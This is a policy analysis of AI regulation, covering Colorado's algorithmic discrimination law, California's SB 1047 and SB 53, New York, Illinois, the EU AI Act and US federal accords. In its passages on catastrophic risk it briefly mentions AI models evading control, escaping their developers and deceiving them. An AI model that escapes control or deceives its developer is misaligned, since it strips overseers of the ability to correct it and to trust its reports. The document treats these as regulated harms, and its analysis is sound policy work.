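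In the 1970s the political scientist James Q. Wilson built a wider scheme on the same idea. He sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or many. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) describes the scheme. The AI examples in the table are not Wilson's.

| Who gains | Who pays | Type of politics | Older example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
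| A few | A few | Interest-group | Workplace safety rules | Limits on digital copies of actors |
| A few | Many | Client | Sugar subsidies | Tax breaks for data centres |
| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial | Car safety rules | A duty to test hiring software for bias |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian | The creation of Social Security | Tax-funded retraining for displaced workers |

Most laws on diffuse harms fall under what Wilson calls entrepreneurial politics, where the opponents are organised and the people who would benefit are not. Such a law usually needs a scandal or a determined politician to pass. Gustavsson notes that its supporters tend to present the problem as an evil and, if possible, personify it in a company or a victim. Wilson's theory can therefore explain how named victims helped to pass the deepfake laws, but only as a substitute for organisation.

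*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter based on Wilson's scheme, advises opponents to delay, because public attention soon moves on. It also argues that Wilson's categories are less fixed than they look, because politicians can write a bill to change who bears its costs. It therefore classifies issues by which side is organised.

Both theories predict weak law on diffuse harms without relying on dread, but taken literally they predict less law than exists. Melnick notes in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* that clean air is a textbook case of a benefit spread thinly over millions of people, yet Congress passed strict laws to protect it. He credits environmental groups that could threaten to turn inattentive voters against a legislator, and two parties that competed for those voters. Greg Wetstone, who worked for one of these groups, told a 1998 conference, "When the media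 pays attention, we win." He added that they lost when the issue was highly technical or settled in private.

### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's 2024 law covered "high-risk" AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. It would have required developers of these systems, and businesses using them, to take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained of a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A month later, Polis, the attorney general and the law's sponsors called for changes.

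The Colorado General Assembly's *SB25-318* (2025) records that a Senate committee killed a bill to amend the law in May 2025, a week after the bill's introduction. Polis then put the law on the agenda of a special session in August. Simon's *Colorado's AI Act* cites an Axios Denver analysis finding that more than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence a single bill in that session. Negotiations broke down over how much liability developers should share with the businesses that use their systems. Legislators gave up on a 13-page rewrite and moved the law's starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

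Simon saw this as a defeat for the technology industry, because the law's main provisions survived. But because of the delay, no company yet had to follow the law when Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court in April 2026. Under the original timetable, it would already have been in force for two months. xAI relied mainly on a free speech argument, and the US Justice Department joined the case with an equal protection argument, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement, with the state attorney general's agreement.

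Legislators introduced a replacement four days later. It passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, LawFuel reports, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The table compares the two laws.

| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable steps by developers and users | No separate duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk assessments | Required regularly | Not required |
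| Notice | Detailed disclosures in advance | A notice that software is in use, and an explanation within 30 days of a bad outcome |
| Individual rights | Appeal | Correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The replacement law helps people whom software rejected because of a factual mistake. It does much less about bias, which shows up only across many decisions. Suppose a system rejects 600 of 1,000 male applicants and 750 of 1,000 equally qualified women. About 150 women lost out because of the bias, but nobody can tell which ones. Each rejected woman could be told, truthfully, that the software ranked her too low and still have no evidence of discrimination. Finding the bias requires testing the system on many applicants, which the replacement doesn't mandate.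 Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, described the new one as "whittled down to no testing, no requirements".

In *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, Woodruff (2026) reports that Rodriguez, a sponsor of the law, blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent. A sponsor has a clear reason to blame lobbyists, and the law's supporters admitted within weeks that it had real problems. Consumer advocates also sat on the task force that negotiated the replacement, and the task force released a draft nearly identical to that replacement in March, before xAI sued. But its meetings were not fully open to the public, and Wetstone would have expected consumer advocates to lose in that setting.

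The supporters were organised too. Colorado Politics (2025) lists labour unions, the American Civil Liberties Union and consumer groups behind Rodriguez's special-session bill. Colorado is therefore partly a case of interest-group politics, in which both sides had lobbyists but one had many more. The costs extended beyond a few technology firms to the hospitals, banks and ordinary employers that use such software. Many of these businesses already belonged to chambers of commerce and trade associations that could lobby for them, although Olson's theory might lead us to expect them to free ride.

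Neither version is in force in early December 2026. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the April court order covers it too and bars enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Enforcement was still suspended in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

Lobbying has since moved to the detailed rules. The attorney general promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve more months (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer groups pressed for stronger rules.

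### Virginia, New York and the European Union

Virginia's legislature narrowly passed a similar bill in early 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March, arguing that it would burden small firms most and that existing laws already covered discrimination. In New York, bill S 1169 would require independent audits of high-risk systems and let people sue over harm those systems cause. The state Senate passed it in June 2025, but the Assembly didn't vote on it before the session ended. That month, both chambers passed a bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

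Even a law in force may have little effect. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 published audits. The law applies only to tools that largely replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify, so some of those without a published audit may be acting legally. Applicants can't easily tell whether an employer is breaking the law, so few people are in a position to complain.

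The EU has also delayed its rules, though in a different way. Its AI Act requires testing, documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and lending. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments moved most of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The same amendments, which the European Parliament approved in a single vote, also banned nudification apps. They sped up protection for identifiable victims while delaying protection against discrimination, a diffuse harm.

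A practical reason for the EU's delay was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. Legislators can ban fake nudes without a technical standard, but they can't require hiring software to be fair until somebody decides how to measure fairness. This would slow down laws on bias even if voters dreaded bias and no company lobbied against the laws.

Some laws on biased software have survived. In 2024, Illinois extended its human rights law to employers' use of AI, effective January 2026. California's rules on automated decisions come from its privacy law and cover only systems that make significant decisions without real human involvement. They start on the same day as Colorado's (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Illinois and California both added to an existing law, as legislators did with deepfakes.

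The same pattern appears within Colorado. CAID's *State Spotlight*, which analyses the state's AI bills since 2021, found that successful bills tended to have identifiable victims, rely on existing law and avoid intense industry opposition. Governor Polis signed two laws on deepfakes in 2024 and a third in 2025, while two bills on price-setting algorithms failed and he vetoed another. The state and governor were the same in each case, but deepfakes have more vivid victims and weaker defenders than pricing software, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

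### Federal attempts to block state laws

Companies that dislike state AI laws can fight them one by one or ask the federal government to override them all. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. Governor Polis supported the idea and 40 state attorneys general opposed it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban from the bill.

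Opponents had warned that the ban would also wipe out laws protecting children online. Laws on diffuse harms therefore benefited from being threatened alongside much more popular ones. President Trump's December 2025 executive order separated the two by proposing to leave child safety to the states while criticising Colorado's discrimination law by name. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the order targeted this law as "excessive State regulation". The order also created the Justice Department task force that later joined xAI's case.

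Federal pressure can explain only part of what happened in Colorado. LexBlog notes that attempts to amend the law began in 2024, well before the order. But Rodriguez cited the Trump administration's approach as one reason for accepting a weaker bill.

The order also gives a reason to doubt that Colorado is a typical case of diffuse harm. It said that a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal results for different groups. American politicians have argued for decades over whether unequal results count as discrimination when nobody intended them. That dispute affects laws on bias but would not affect a law on, say, the environmental effects of AI.

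xAI also sued over Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. There the state opposed the company's request, and in September 2026 a federal judge let enforcement continue (MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026)). The contrast with Colorado is tempting but says little about how judges see the two harms. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge ruled against xAI mainly because it had waited almost three months to sue. The states' behaviour differed more clearly. Minnesota defended a law it wanted to keep, whereas Colorado agreed to pause one that it was already rewriting.

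### Why worry about jobs has produced so little law

Job loss best shows the difference between worry and dread. The surveys described earlier found that large majorities of Americans worry about it and want the government to protect workers, but the main legal response so far has been to collect information.

Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut employers that file a legally required notice of mass layoffs have had to say whether AI was involved. Mills describes Connecticut as among the first states to require this. New York added a similar question to its own layoff form in March 2025, and in the first few months no employer answered yes. Employers have little reason to volunteer it. Many may also be unsure of the answer, since a company can cut staff because of AI, weak sales and high interest rates at the same time. And a company that only stops hiring junior staff doesn't have to file a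 notice.

Olson's theory explains the lack of laws well. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* observes that future victims of gun violence can't organise because they don't yet know who they are, and the same is true of people who will lose their jobs to AI in three years. Legislatures have done more for threatened occupations that already have a union. In 2024 California passed a law, backed by the actors' union, that limits contracts letting studios replace actors with digital copies. The Teamsters union twice got a bill through California's legislature to require a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it both times. Clerks and customer service workers face similar risks, but few of them have a union to push for such laws.

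Dread would not predict this difference, because losing an acting job is no more frightening than losing an office job. But the content of the laws may matter as much as the unions. A rule about copying an actor's face is easy to write and affects one industry. A law against job loss in general is much harder to specify. Banning useful software would raise prices for everyone, and paying for retraining would cost taxpayers money. People who can't think of a law that would work are unlikely to demand one, even if they are very worried.

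### Why data centres are different

The harms from data centres can also be spread across many people. Data centres use electricity and water that others need, and the power plants that supply them pollute the air. A rise of a few dollars in everyone's power bill is as hard to organise around as bias in hiring. The companies that benefit are large and have money to lobby. Under Wilson's scheme, this would be client politics, in which the companies usually win.

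In November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

Dread is a poor explanation for complaints about data centres. On the five dread scales, a data centre might score 6 for involuntariness, 5 for lack of control, 1 for killing many at once, and 2 each for gut-level dread and severity. These guesses average 3.2, compared with 3.6 for motor vehicles. Involuntariness and lack of control make up most of the total, and they explain the complaints better, because nobody asked the neighbours and a household can't do much about the local water supply or the price of electricity.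 Chauncey Starr's finding that people tolerate far greater risks when they choose them also suggests that involuntariness matters here.

But these two scales can't explain why data centres and hiring software fared so differently. In the earlier illustrative scores, biased hiring got 6 on both, so it is at least as involuntary and uncontrollable as a data centre. Three other differences seem more important.

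Residents can see a data centre, or at least the plans for one, and they know whom to blame, unlike most rejected job applicants.

The harm is also concentrated in one place, though it can look diffuse at the state level. A homeowner who expects a $300,000 house to lose 5 percent of its value has $15,000 at stake, compared with $10 per person in the clean-air example. A few hundred neighbours with that much to lose are the kind of small group that Olson expected to organise.

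Finally, residents had a simple way to stop it. They were already at the polls for the midterms, and voting no took a few seconds. Although each resident had little control, together they had a lot, which may be why feeling powerless against the company led them to act instead of giving up.

The near-sweep probably exaggerates how strong the opposition is in general, because local measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. Companies have more influence in state capitals. Axios (2026) used records of which bills lobbyists were watching to predict that "data centers vs. the environment" would be one of the two main battles of Colorado's 2026 session.

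### How to tell psychology from interest-group politics

Few people dread biased hiring, and organised businesses oppose laws against it, so either low dread or business opposition could explain why such a law fails. Separating the two explanations requires cases where they lead to different predictions.

| Comparison | If feelings matter most | If organisation matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on catastrophic harm and on bias that cost companies about the same | Stricter rules on catastrophe | Similar rules |
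| Job loss in occupations with and without strong unions | Similar rules | More rules where unions are strong |
| The same bias rule before voters and before legislators | Little support in either place | Voters pass it, legislators don't |
| A bias case with a named victim | New laws soon afterwards | Little change until supporters organise |

The first comparison is useful because protection from an AI catastrophe would benefit everyone, so nobody has a special reason to campaign for it. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* makes this point about asteroids. An impact could wipe out humanity and hardly anyone opposes preparing for one, but no strong group demands it. If governments regulate AI catastrophe much more strictly than bias at a similar cost to companies, the difference can't be explained by how well interest groups are organised alone.

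Derek Mobley's lawsuit against the software company Workday partly tests the last comparison. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after more than 100 employers that used Workday's hiring tools turned him down. Workday denies discriminating. In May 2025 a judge let his age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants nationwide. A year later Colorado repealed its law. A named victim and a lawsuit were evidently not enough to keep the law in place, though a middle-aged job applicant may arouse less sympathy than a teenager, and Mobley's case got much less attention than the chatbot cases.

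Colorado's timeline fits an explanation based on organised interests better than one based on dread. Legislators passed the 2024 law without any famous victim or scandal, which dread-risk psychology would not predict. They repealed it after two years of lobbying and a lawsuit, with no sign that the public had become less worried about bias. Elections may also matter. Miller, Witko and Woods argue in *How the Unorganized Mass Public (Sometimes) Gets Represented in Regulatory Politics* that regulators serve the public better when voters can more easily punish the officials responsible. If so, bias rules should be stronger in states with close elections, even where people dread bias no more than elsewhere.

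Better evidence would come from a random sample of AI bills, because most bills fail and the well-known ones are unusual. For each bill, researchers could record how strict it was, how much it would cost companies and how many lobbyists worked on each side. A separate group of people could rate how much they dread the harm the bill addresses and how easily they can picture a victim. If dread no longer predicts which bills pass once the researchers account for lobbying, the two sides' organisation is the better explanation.

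The effect of lobbying would still be hard to interpret because companies choose which bills to target. They may lobby hardest against strict bills that are likely to pass, which would make lobbying look less effective than it is. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing bills from before and after a sudden change on one side, such as a new union contract, a large donation to a campaign group or a company's decision to stop lobbying. Dread ratings collected at both times could then show whether the law changed with public feeling or only with lobbying.

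## How catastrophic AI risk has been regulated

The dread prediction should hold best for catastrophic harm. AI-enabled pandemics and loss of control rank near the top of the dread scales, so the prediction is that governments would regulate them early and strictly. Governments did act early, before any AI catastrophe had happened. But the American laws mostly require large AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None of them requires official approval before a company releases a model.

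### California's two attempts

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes an early version, which came fairly close to licensing. Before training a very large model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out "hazardous capabilities", such as helping someone make a biological weapon that causes mass casualties. If it could, it had to certify this to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. If it couldn't, it had to take precautions, including a way to shut the model down. The developer didn't need the agency's approval to go ahead in either case.

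By August, legislators had dropped the certificate. The final text, which appears in AGORA's database of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required developers to take reasonable care and banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

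Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost. A small model might be just as dangerous, and a large one might be doing only routine work, so the bill could give people "a false sense of security". Earlier that month he had said it could have a "chilling effect on the industry", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, which also reports that startups, large technology companies and several Democratic members of Congress fiercely opposed the bill.

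Newsom also brought in experts to advise the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). In June 2025 the experts recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put those recommendations into law, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which had campaigned for SB 1047, called SB 53 that bill's "weaker sequel" (*AISN 63 California's SB 53 passes the legislature*). The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

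| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Harm | Mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure or crimes a model commits largely by itself | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident involving such weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control |
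| Before release | Test the model, add safeguards, and don't release it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and a summary of risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
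| New oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None |

Operations are the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. In early 2024 the largest models had used about 10²⁵ operations, so SB 1047 was meant for the next generation of models.

SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines than SB 53 does. A developer that had spent $100 million on computing could have paid up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a second, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

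SB 53 requires each large developer to write its own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its framework. The law doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet, so a company that promises more takes a bigger legal risk. A company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Legislators weakened SB 53 again shortly before passing it. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis that calls the bill "very light-touch", they removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. If a model escapes its developer's control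 and hurts nobody, the developer now has to report it only if the model also deceived the developer in a way that made catastrophe materially more likely. This is a strange gap in a law meant to gather information, because near misses are a good way to learn about a danger before anyone dies.

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 doesn't explain the changes made in SB 53. He had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, yet SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold and adds one for revenue. His own experts had cautioned against thresholds based on the developer's size, as the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups pointed out. SB 53 does place a lighter burden on companies. Newsom may have been sincere, since a badly drawn threshold does less damage when the duties are light, but the cost to companies explains the cuts better than his criticism of the threshold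 does.

### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's RAISE Act was similarly narrowed in under a year. The version both chambers passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and Orrick confirms that the amendments match her terms.

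Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026. It largely copies California's thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and requirement to publish frameworks. It is somewhat stricter on reporting, which companies must do within 72 hours, and on repeat violations, which can bring a $3 million penalty. It takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois went further with a law that its governor signed on 6 July. According to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the law requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, report critical incidents within 72 hours and undergo an independent audit every year. They must also file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model (one of the most advanced models). Violations carry civil penalties. According to Brennen, Connecticut only protected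 whistleblowers at frontier developers and did not require risk assessments, incident reports or audits.

Audit requirements may be coming back. In July, both chambers in Massachusetts passed frontier-model rules as part of an economic development bill. The rules would require yearly audits, as well as an outside evaluation of a company's models within 30 days of each report it publishes on catastrophic risk. SB 53 may therefore become a starting point for other states, though so far every addition has concerned checking and reporting, and none limits what companies may release.

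### The European Union

The EU places broader duties on developers. Since August 2025, the AI Act has presumed that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models for weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. AFP (2026) contrasts these binding rules with the American reliance on voluntary commitments.

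In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign decide in advance how much risk they will accept and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release. Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both still have to obey the Act.

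The largest fine for skipping safety tests on a model that might help someone build a weapon is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For selling software that makes fake nudes, the limit is 7 percent or €35 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million for the first offense and €700 million for the second. Dread scores would suggest a larger fine for the weapon risk. But legislators were banning nudification software, which had almost no defenders, while they were supervising AI models that are very useful.

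### How far this is from a licence

An American nuclear plant can't open until its applicant shows that it is safe and a regulator approves it. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a developer can publish its risk summary on the day it releases the model, and the state can't object. To act against a company, the state has to show that the company broke a rule, often one the company wrote.

Illinois's system is closer to registration than to licensing, since a company can go ahead once it has filed its statement and paid. The EU doesn't require advance approval either, but the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. New York legislators proposed licences for high-risk advanced AI, but Steptoe lists the bill as failed. Most AI bills fail, so this failure is weak evidence about whether legislators would accept licensing after a disaster.

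Some of this difference probably has nothing to do with fear. The federal government had built reactors itself before it licensed private ones, so it employed engineers who could judge an application. Most of the expertise on advanced AI is inside the companies, and there is no agreed test for proving a model safe. A licensing office opened now would have to rely heavily on applicants' own tests.

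Dread-risk psychology predicts that unfamiliar harms will lead to disclosure and incident reporting rules, so the laws look more like a response to unfamiliarity than to dread. But these rules are also among the cheapest for companies to follow, so lobbying could explain them just as well.

### Who pushed for these laws

Campaign groups and scientists put catastrophic risk on California's agenda. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy. The Senate committee listed 41 supporters in April 2024, mostly AI safety groups, small technology companies and investors. An ironworkers' council and a network of progressive activists were among the few supporters with a wide membership. The nine opponents were mainly trade associations.

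The committee's analysis relies on warnings from people in the field to explain why the bill was urgent. It quotes the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development and the later statement on the risk of extinction from AI, whose signatories included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody could testify as the victim of an AI catastrophe, whereas parents who had lost children campaigned for the chatbot laws.

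Polls taken during the fight over SB 1047 don't reveal much public alarm. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, found that 59 percent of Californians supported the bill in July 2024 and 70 percent in late August. In a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, 28 percent supported it and 46 percent opposed it after being told that it could expose small startups to fines of tens of millions of dollars. Each side commissioned a question worded in its favour. If wording can change support that much, most people had probably not thought about the bill, and a legislator could learn little from either result.

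Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and others sponsored SB 53, according to the California State Assembly. Anthropic supported the bill, writing that it would "formalize practices" that the company and many other leading developers already followed. Anthropic also praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and argued that without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety.

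That argument is reasonable, since a company that tests carefully loses time to a rival that doesn't. It is also convenient for companies, because a law that requires what a company already does adds little to its work and binds its competitors. Whatever their motives, company leaders who warn about catastrophe can help pass a law while keeping it mild.

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no duties for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after ChatGPT became popular. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation instead, partly to protect their own AI companies. Researchers and the European Parliament argued for binding duties, and the final law was a compromise.

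### Washington's voluntary approach

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the federal government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos, which caused concern in Washington and Brussels, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Early in May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

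Trump was due to sign an order on such reviews on 21 May but cancelled the event. He said he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China, according to Newsday. On 2 June he signed a milder version, which invites companies to submit models for review before release. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30. The government kept the details of the review process confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked the president to publish them (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

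The administration's legislative plan would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Yet Brennen notes that officials have restricted or delayed the release of some of the most advanced models on national-security grounds. This is some of what a licensing agency would do, but officials are using their discretion instead of following set rules. Their decisions can be stricter than any state law, but a company can't know in advance what standard it has to meet, and the next official may apply a different one or none.

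On 14 September 2026 Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). He was responding to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who wanted more government oversight after a series of hacks involving AI agents. Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

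Fifteen days later he signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of the largest AI companies. Under its main commitments, as reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company will set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It includes the outside audits that California had dropped, but nobody can fine a company for ignoring it.

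Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Amodei was more cautious and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time" but doesn't commit the government to doing so.

### Why the rules are so mild

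One explanation is that when a disaster hasn't happened yet, people don't dread it enough to demand strict laws. This fits Newsom's record, since he signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks" in the same month he vetoed SB 1047. In the Engagious focus groups, an account of a real incident also alarmed conservatives who had been unmoved by executives' warnings.

People already dreaded nuclear power in 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, so a technology doesn't need its own disaster to become frightening. But the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown people what the underlying physics could do, while their images of AI catastrophe have come mostly from films. The hacks of 2026 gave people something real to picture, and the president went from dismissing new guardrails to signing an accord in about two weeks, though the accord was voluntary.

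Alternatively, people may be frightened enough but see no remedy that would work. Newsom's veto message seems to fit this explanation, since he accepted the danger and rejected the method. But voters do seem to see remedies they think would work. Large majorities support independent safety standards, and the focus groups liked government testing and an emergency off switch. Voters may be too optimistic about these measures. Doubts about the remedy matter more among officials, who have to choose a threshold and defend it to the companies.

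The third explanation is that fear of catastrophe reaches legislators through scientists, campaigners and executives more than through voters. This fits the laws of 2024 and 2025 best, because legislators took up catastrophic risk within a year or so of the scientists' public warnings, when few voters named AI as a priority. It also helps explain why the laws are mild, since the people who conveyed the fear included executives who would have to obey the laws, and other powerful companies opposed any rules. Scientists also led the response to gene splicing, and that response also produced limited rules without a national statute.

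If this is right, it does little to support dread-risk psychology. Dread had little effect on experts' risk judgments in the 1980s data, and the German AI experts rated loss of control as less risky than the public did. The scientists who signed the extinction statement may have been reporting what they thought AI would soon be able to do, without feeling any particular dread. Nobody has given them the nine scales, so we don't know whether they felt it.

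Voters may have begun to matter more in 2026. Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting, held five weeks before the midterms, as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. A serious accident would help show which explanation is better. If legislators then brought in licences or bans, it would suggest that they had not done so earlier because there had been no disaster people could picture. The companies' influence would be the better explanation if the public was alarmed and companies still only had to file more reports.

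## What counts of AI laws and policy documents show

The laws on deepfakes, chatbots, hiring software and advanced AI models became well known partly because they followed shocking events or hard political fights, so they may not be typical. Counting every document in a large archive avoids this problem but doesn't show how each one came about. If dread drives regulation, the most frightening harms should be covered in the most detail across the whole archive.

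### How MIT researchers scored federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 US federal government documents on AI from the AGORA archive, including bills, statutes and executive orders. Each document's last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, took place between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The researchers used a list of 24 AI risks that MIT had drawn from 74 earlier frameworks.

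For each document and each risk, a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose one of three scores:

- 1: the document doesn't mention the risk
- 2: it mentions the risk in a few sentences at most, with no specific measures
- 3: it sets out measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more

Hung and colleagues then calculated two figures for each risk:

breadth = documents scoring 2 or 3 / 684

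depth = documents scoring 3 / documents scoring 2 or 3

For example, 87 documents mention unfair discrimination (a breadth of 12.7 percent), and 37 of those treat it in detail (a depth of 42.5 percent). Multiplying breadth by depth gives the share of all documents that treat the risk in detail, 5.4 percent.

| Risk | Mentions | Detailed treatments | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 48.5% | 22.0% |
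| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 | 23.4% | 38.8% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 48 | 16.4% | 42.9% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 18.0% | 32.5% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 12.7% | 42.5% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 | 12.0% | 29.3% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 5.6% | 26.3% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 | 5.3% | 19.4% |
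| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 | 2.3% | 0% |

No risk has a depth above 50 percent. Toxic content, a category that includes child sexual abuse material, has the highest depth. Only 38 documents mention it, but 44.7 percent of them set out what to do about it.

The figures for fraud and weapons may be swapped. An appendix to the study gives each of these risks the other's definition, and the study lists fraud under the number that MIT's original list gives to weapons. If the labels are wrong, the correct counts are 62 detailed treatments of weapons and 48 of fraud.

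### What the counts can't measure

The counts are better evidence about which harms reach the policy agenda than about which ones get regulated. Most documents in AGORA are government proposals, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and a bill that died in committee counts as much as a statute or a major executive order.

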